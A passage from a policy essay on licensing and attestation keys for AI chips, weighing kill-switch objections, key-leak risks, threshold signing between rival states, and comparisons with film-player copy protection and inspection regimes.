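Nvidia has accepted tracking but argued against any built-in means of disabling a chip. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that such a feature would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI data centres, and an owner could not remove a flaw in the hardware.

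Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber wrote that the government's access undermined users' confidence.

CNAS had anticipated part of this objection. It proposed licences that users would know about, mainly for data-centre chips, and rejected secret monitoring and back doors. Licensing would put a hospital's scanner at risk only if the scanner relied on a licensed chip, perhaps through a cloud service.

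A stolen licence-signing key would also not let a thief shut chips down. A chip stops when no valid licence arrives, so the thief could use the key only to keep chips running. An attacker who wanted to stop them would have to block licence renewals or install harmful firmware.

The danger from the authority itself is harder to remove. The authority could refuse renewals for political reasons, or a fault could stop it from issuing them. Suppose licences last 90 days, renewals are spread evenly through the year, and each chip renews only on its last day. A nine-day failure would then stop 10% of licensed chips, or 30% if licences lasted 30 days.

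Longer licences reduce this risk but give smugglers more time. On average, a chip that disappears has half its licence left, or 45 days with a 90-day licence and 15 days with a 30-day one. If chips renewed two weeks early, they could keep working through the nine-day failure, but a smuggled chip would then have slightly more time on average.

### What would a leak permit?

A full system of licences and reports would need at least four kinds of secret.

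| Secret | What a thief could do | Could the authority revoke it? | Who could hold it between rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-signing key | License any chip, including smuggled ones | Yes, on chips that receive a replacement key | Several states together |
| Firmware-signing key | Make chips ignore licences, send false reports or stop working | Only if the hardware can accept another key | The manufacturer, with other states also signing |
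| A chip's attestation key | Pretend to be that chip | Yes, one chip at a time | Only the chip, in its owner's building |
| Key that certifies attestation keys | Invent chips that appear genuine | Yes, but genuine chips would need new certificates | The manufacturer, under outside supervision |

Revoking a stolen licence-signing key would protect honest owners' chips but might not affect the thief's. The authority could send every chip a new public key, but someone using forged licences would not install it.

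Expiry would help if the authority signed licences with short-lived keys, certified by an offline key as in the DNS root, and if each chip had a clock its owner could not turn back.

A stolen firmware-signing key would do more harm, because the firmware may check the licence and prepare the reports. A version counter would not stop the thief. Designers would have to put a reserve key in the hardware before selling the chip, or a leak would be as permanent as the leak of MSI's Boot Guard keys.

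An attestation key is much easier to replace. If every chip has its own key, a server can reject a stolen one without affecting other chips, whereas 100,000 phones might share an Android key. The server first has to discover the theft, however. Two reports signed with the same key from different places would be strong evidence, but a careful thief would stop the original chip from reporting. TEE.fail also showed that someone with physical access to a server can forge its attestations cheaply.

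### Keys that two rivals must share

For export controls, the United States could let Nvidia or the Commerce Department hold the signing keys. This would not require China's agreement, but China could refuse to buy the chips. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under US rules. Nvidia denied that the back door existed. Buyers of a licensed chip would already know that a foreign authority could let the licence lapse.

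*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), by 15 security experts including Matthew Green and Bruce Schneier, considered a problem similar to keeping the keys for AI chips secret. Some governments wanted companies to give police a way to read encrypted messages. The experts warned that whoever held the keys would become a target, because an intruder could use them to read everyone's messages.

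They also doubted that countries could agree on who should have access. If a British developer's messaging app had users in China, would the developer have to give the Chinese police access? Someone would have to decide which governments deserved access and check how they used it.

The comparison with AI chips is imperfect because the police would need keys that decrypt, whereas a licensing authority needs keys that sign. Only a stolen decryption key can expose years of old messages. An authority that rarely uses its signing key can also keep it offline, but police forces would want access every day.

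Licences could require frequent signatures too. Five million chips with 90-day licences would need more than 55,000 renewals a day, far too many for people to approve at a ceremony. The authority could instead sign one list of all approved chips each quarter, but then it could not withdraw a licence between lists.

Threshold signing would avoid giving the whole key to one state, but it would not make the rivals trust each other. Suppose the key is split into six shares and each of two blocs holds three. If signing takes three shares or fewer, either bloc can license its own chips without the other's consent. With any higher threshold, each bloc can block every licence, including the other bloc's.

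Neutral countries could help by holding some shares of the signing key. Each of the two blocs might hold two shares and three neutral countries one each, with five shares needed to sign a licence. Neither bloc could then issue or block a licence alone. But a bloc that won over one neutral country could block licences, and one that won over all three could issue them. Both blocs would have to believe that the neutral countries could resist pressure and protect their shares from spies.

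The parties would also have to decide what happens when they disagree. If chips stop without a new licence, a diplomatic dispute could shut down data centres in every member country. If chips keep running without one, a party can escape the limits by refusing to sign. Refusing to sign a firmware update could leave a known security flaw unfixed.

### Would AI chips be easier to protect than film players?

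In some ways a licensing authority would have an easier job than AACS LA. It would oversee millions of chips rather than hundreds of millions of players and televisions. Most of the chips are in large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Inspectors can visit these data centres, while film studios could not inspect the devices in their customers' homes.

The chips can also go online, so they are not stateless receivers and don't have to wait for a new disc to receive a revocation, as AACS players do. HDCP's designers had fewer than 10,000 logic gates to work with, but AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars, which is enough to justify good protection, and a tamper-resistant case would add little to the price.

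An attacker also gains less from breaking one chip than from breaking one player. A pirate who decrypts a film can share it with everyone, but someone who removes the limits from a chip gets only that chip's computing power. A large training run would need thousands of such chips. The trained model, however, is a file that people can copy as easily as a film.

The need to unlock thousands of chips might not protect the system for long. If a flaw let people remove the limits with software, unlocking each additional chip would cost almost nothing. Even at $1,000 per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $10 million, a small addition to the hundreds of millions needed to buy them.

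The attackers would also be far more capable than the hobbyists of 2007. A state has laboratories that can take chips apart layer by layer, and it can recruit an engineer or intercept a shipment. It can study one chip for years and destroy hundreds of others in the process. CNAS acknowledged that commercial security features are not usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has the hardware.

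Inspection also has gaps, because inspectors cannot visit a data centre they do not know about. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. A licence would be most useful in a hidden data centre, but the owner would also have the most time to defeat it there.

Chips without the security module would not need a licence. CNAS thought a few allied countries could ensure that every leading AI chip had the module, because they control the supply chain. The exceptions would be chips already sold, unless their owners accepted new firmware, and any chips a rival learned to make itself.

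The studios could also tolerate failures that a treaty might not. If pirates copied half of a studio's films, the studio could still make money from the rest. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a 2024 memo, argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can assure others that no credible attempt to evade the rules would succeed.

### Applying the film model to chips

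Felten's formula for AACS, C/(C + L), gives the share of the protection's value that studios keep if attackers succeed every C weeks and a disc's value lasts about L weeks. For chips, C could be the average time between successful attacks on the security module, and L could be how long a chip stays useful for leading AI work.

If attackers need an average of one year to break the module and a chip remains useful for three, the formula gives 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. To keep 80%, the authority would need a module that took an average of 12 years to break. These figures are invented, and nobody has enough experience with such a module to supply real ones.

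A bigger problem is that the formula gives an average. With C at 12 years, there is about a 22% chance that at least one attack succeeds within three years. A studio might be pleased to keep 80% of its revenue, but a government that feared a single dangerous model would care more about that 22% chance.

The formula also assumes that each attack opens every disc, whereas breaking one chip may expose only that chip. It therefore overstates the risk if attackers have to repeat expensive work on each chip. It also overstates how well revocation works, because it assumes that the authority knows about an attack as soon as someone uses it. SlySoft sold its program openly, but a state would have strong reasons to keep its method secret.

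The meaning of L is also uncertain. A film loses most of its commercial value within months, but a model could remain dangerous for years. Better training methods could also make old chips more useful for some purposes, so the harm prevented by keeping them licensed might not decline steadily.

### What happens when AI does the reverse engineering?

AI may shorten the time needed to break a module. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games, a task that had taken teams of volunteers years.

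*Decompilation on Steroids*, a TechSpot article from the same month, explains that the task suits AI agents because they can automatically compare their reconstructed program with the original, so they can keep trying without a person to judge each attempt.

An attacker can often test a candidate key in a similar way, by checking whether an AACS device key decrypts a disc or whether a stolen signing key produces a valid signature. AI could also help an attacker understand a security module's firmware, much as SGX.Fail had to work out how PowerDVD operated.

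The hobbyists who worked on games had a complete copy of the program and could test it as often as they liked. Chips are harder to study because their firmware may be encrypted and their attestation keys may never leave the hardware. Extracting a key might require opening the case and taking measurements, which is slower than running software and can ruin the chip. The reports on games are therefore good evidence that AI will speed up the study of firmware, but much weaker evidence about physical attacks.

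In the example above, reducing C from one year to three months would cut the protected share from 25% to about 8%. An authority that took a hundred days to replace keys, as AACS LA did in 2007, would then usually face another successful attack before it had finished.

Chip designers can use the same AI tools to find flaws before an attacker does. But after a chip is sold, they can fix only what an update can change, and updates usually can't change the first code a processor runs. A chip sold in 2027 may still be in use in 2031, when its owner could attack that code with AI tools that didn't exist when the chip was designed.

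### What inspectors could and could not rely on

The best argument for using keys is that an inspector can be in only one place at a time, while chips can report their location every day between visits. A smuggler without a laboratory will probably not be able to fake the reports. CNAS suggested starting with firmware updates that add an early form of licence, followed by tamper-evident hardware, on which tampering is still possible but leaves marks that an inspector can find.

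Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If 100 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre were missing, testing 300 at random would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Each chip could sign a random number during the test, so the owner could not pass off an empty case as a working chip. The owner would then have to defeat both the key and the inspection. Rehman pointed out that visits must be random or at very short notice, and "periodic" audits might be neither. With enough warning, an owner could hide evidence of cheating.

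Even if attackers eventually extracted the keys, a few years of secrecy could be valuable. Governments could use the time to negotiate, improve the next generation of chips or set up an inspection service. Keys are a reasonable choice for this purpose, particularly against smugglers, as long as the authority plans for them to be extracted.

The best argument against relying on keys is that nobody may notice when they fail. A state with stolen attestation keys could send validly signed reports of compliance from chips that were doing forbidden work. Its rivals might then be worse off than with no reports, because they would have less reason to send inspectors or spies. The authority could not fix this by guarding its own signing keys more carefully, since the state would take the attestation keys from machines in its own possession.

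This argument seems stronger for a treaty between major powers, where one hidden failure could matter more than years of successful checks. Before signing, the negotiators could assume that every attestation key had already leaked and ask whether inspectors would still find a forbidden training run. If so, the keys only make inspection cheaper and faster. Otherwise, the treaty depends on the keys staying secret in a building controlled by the party with the most reason to extract them.
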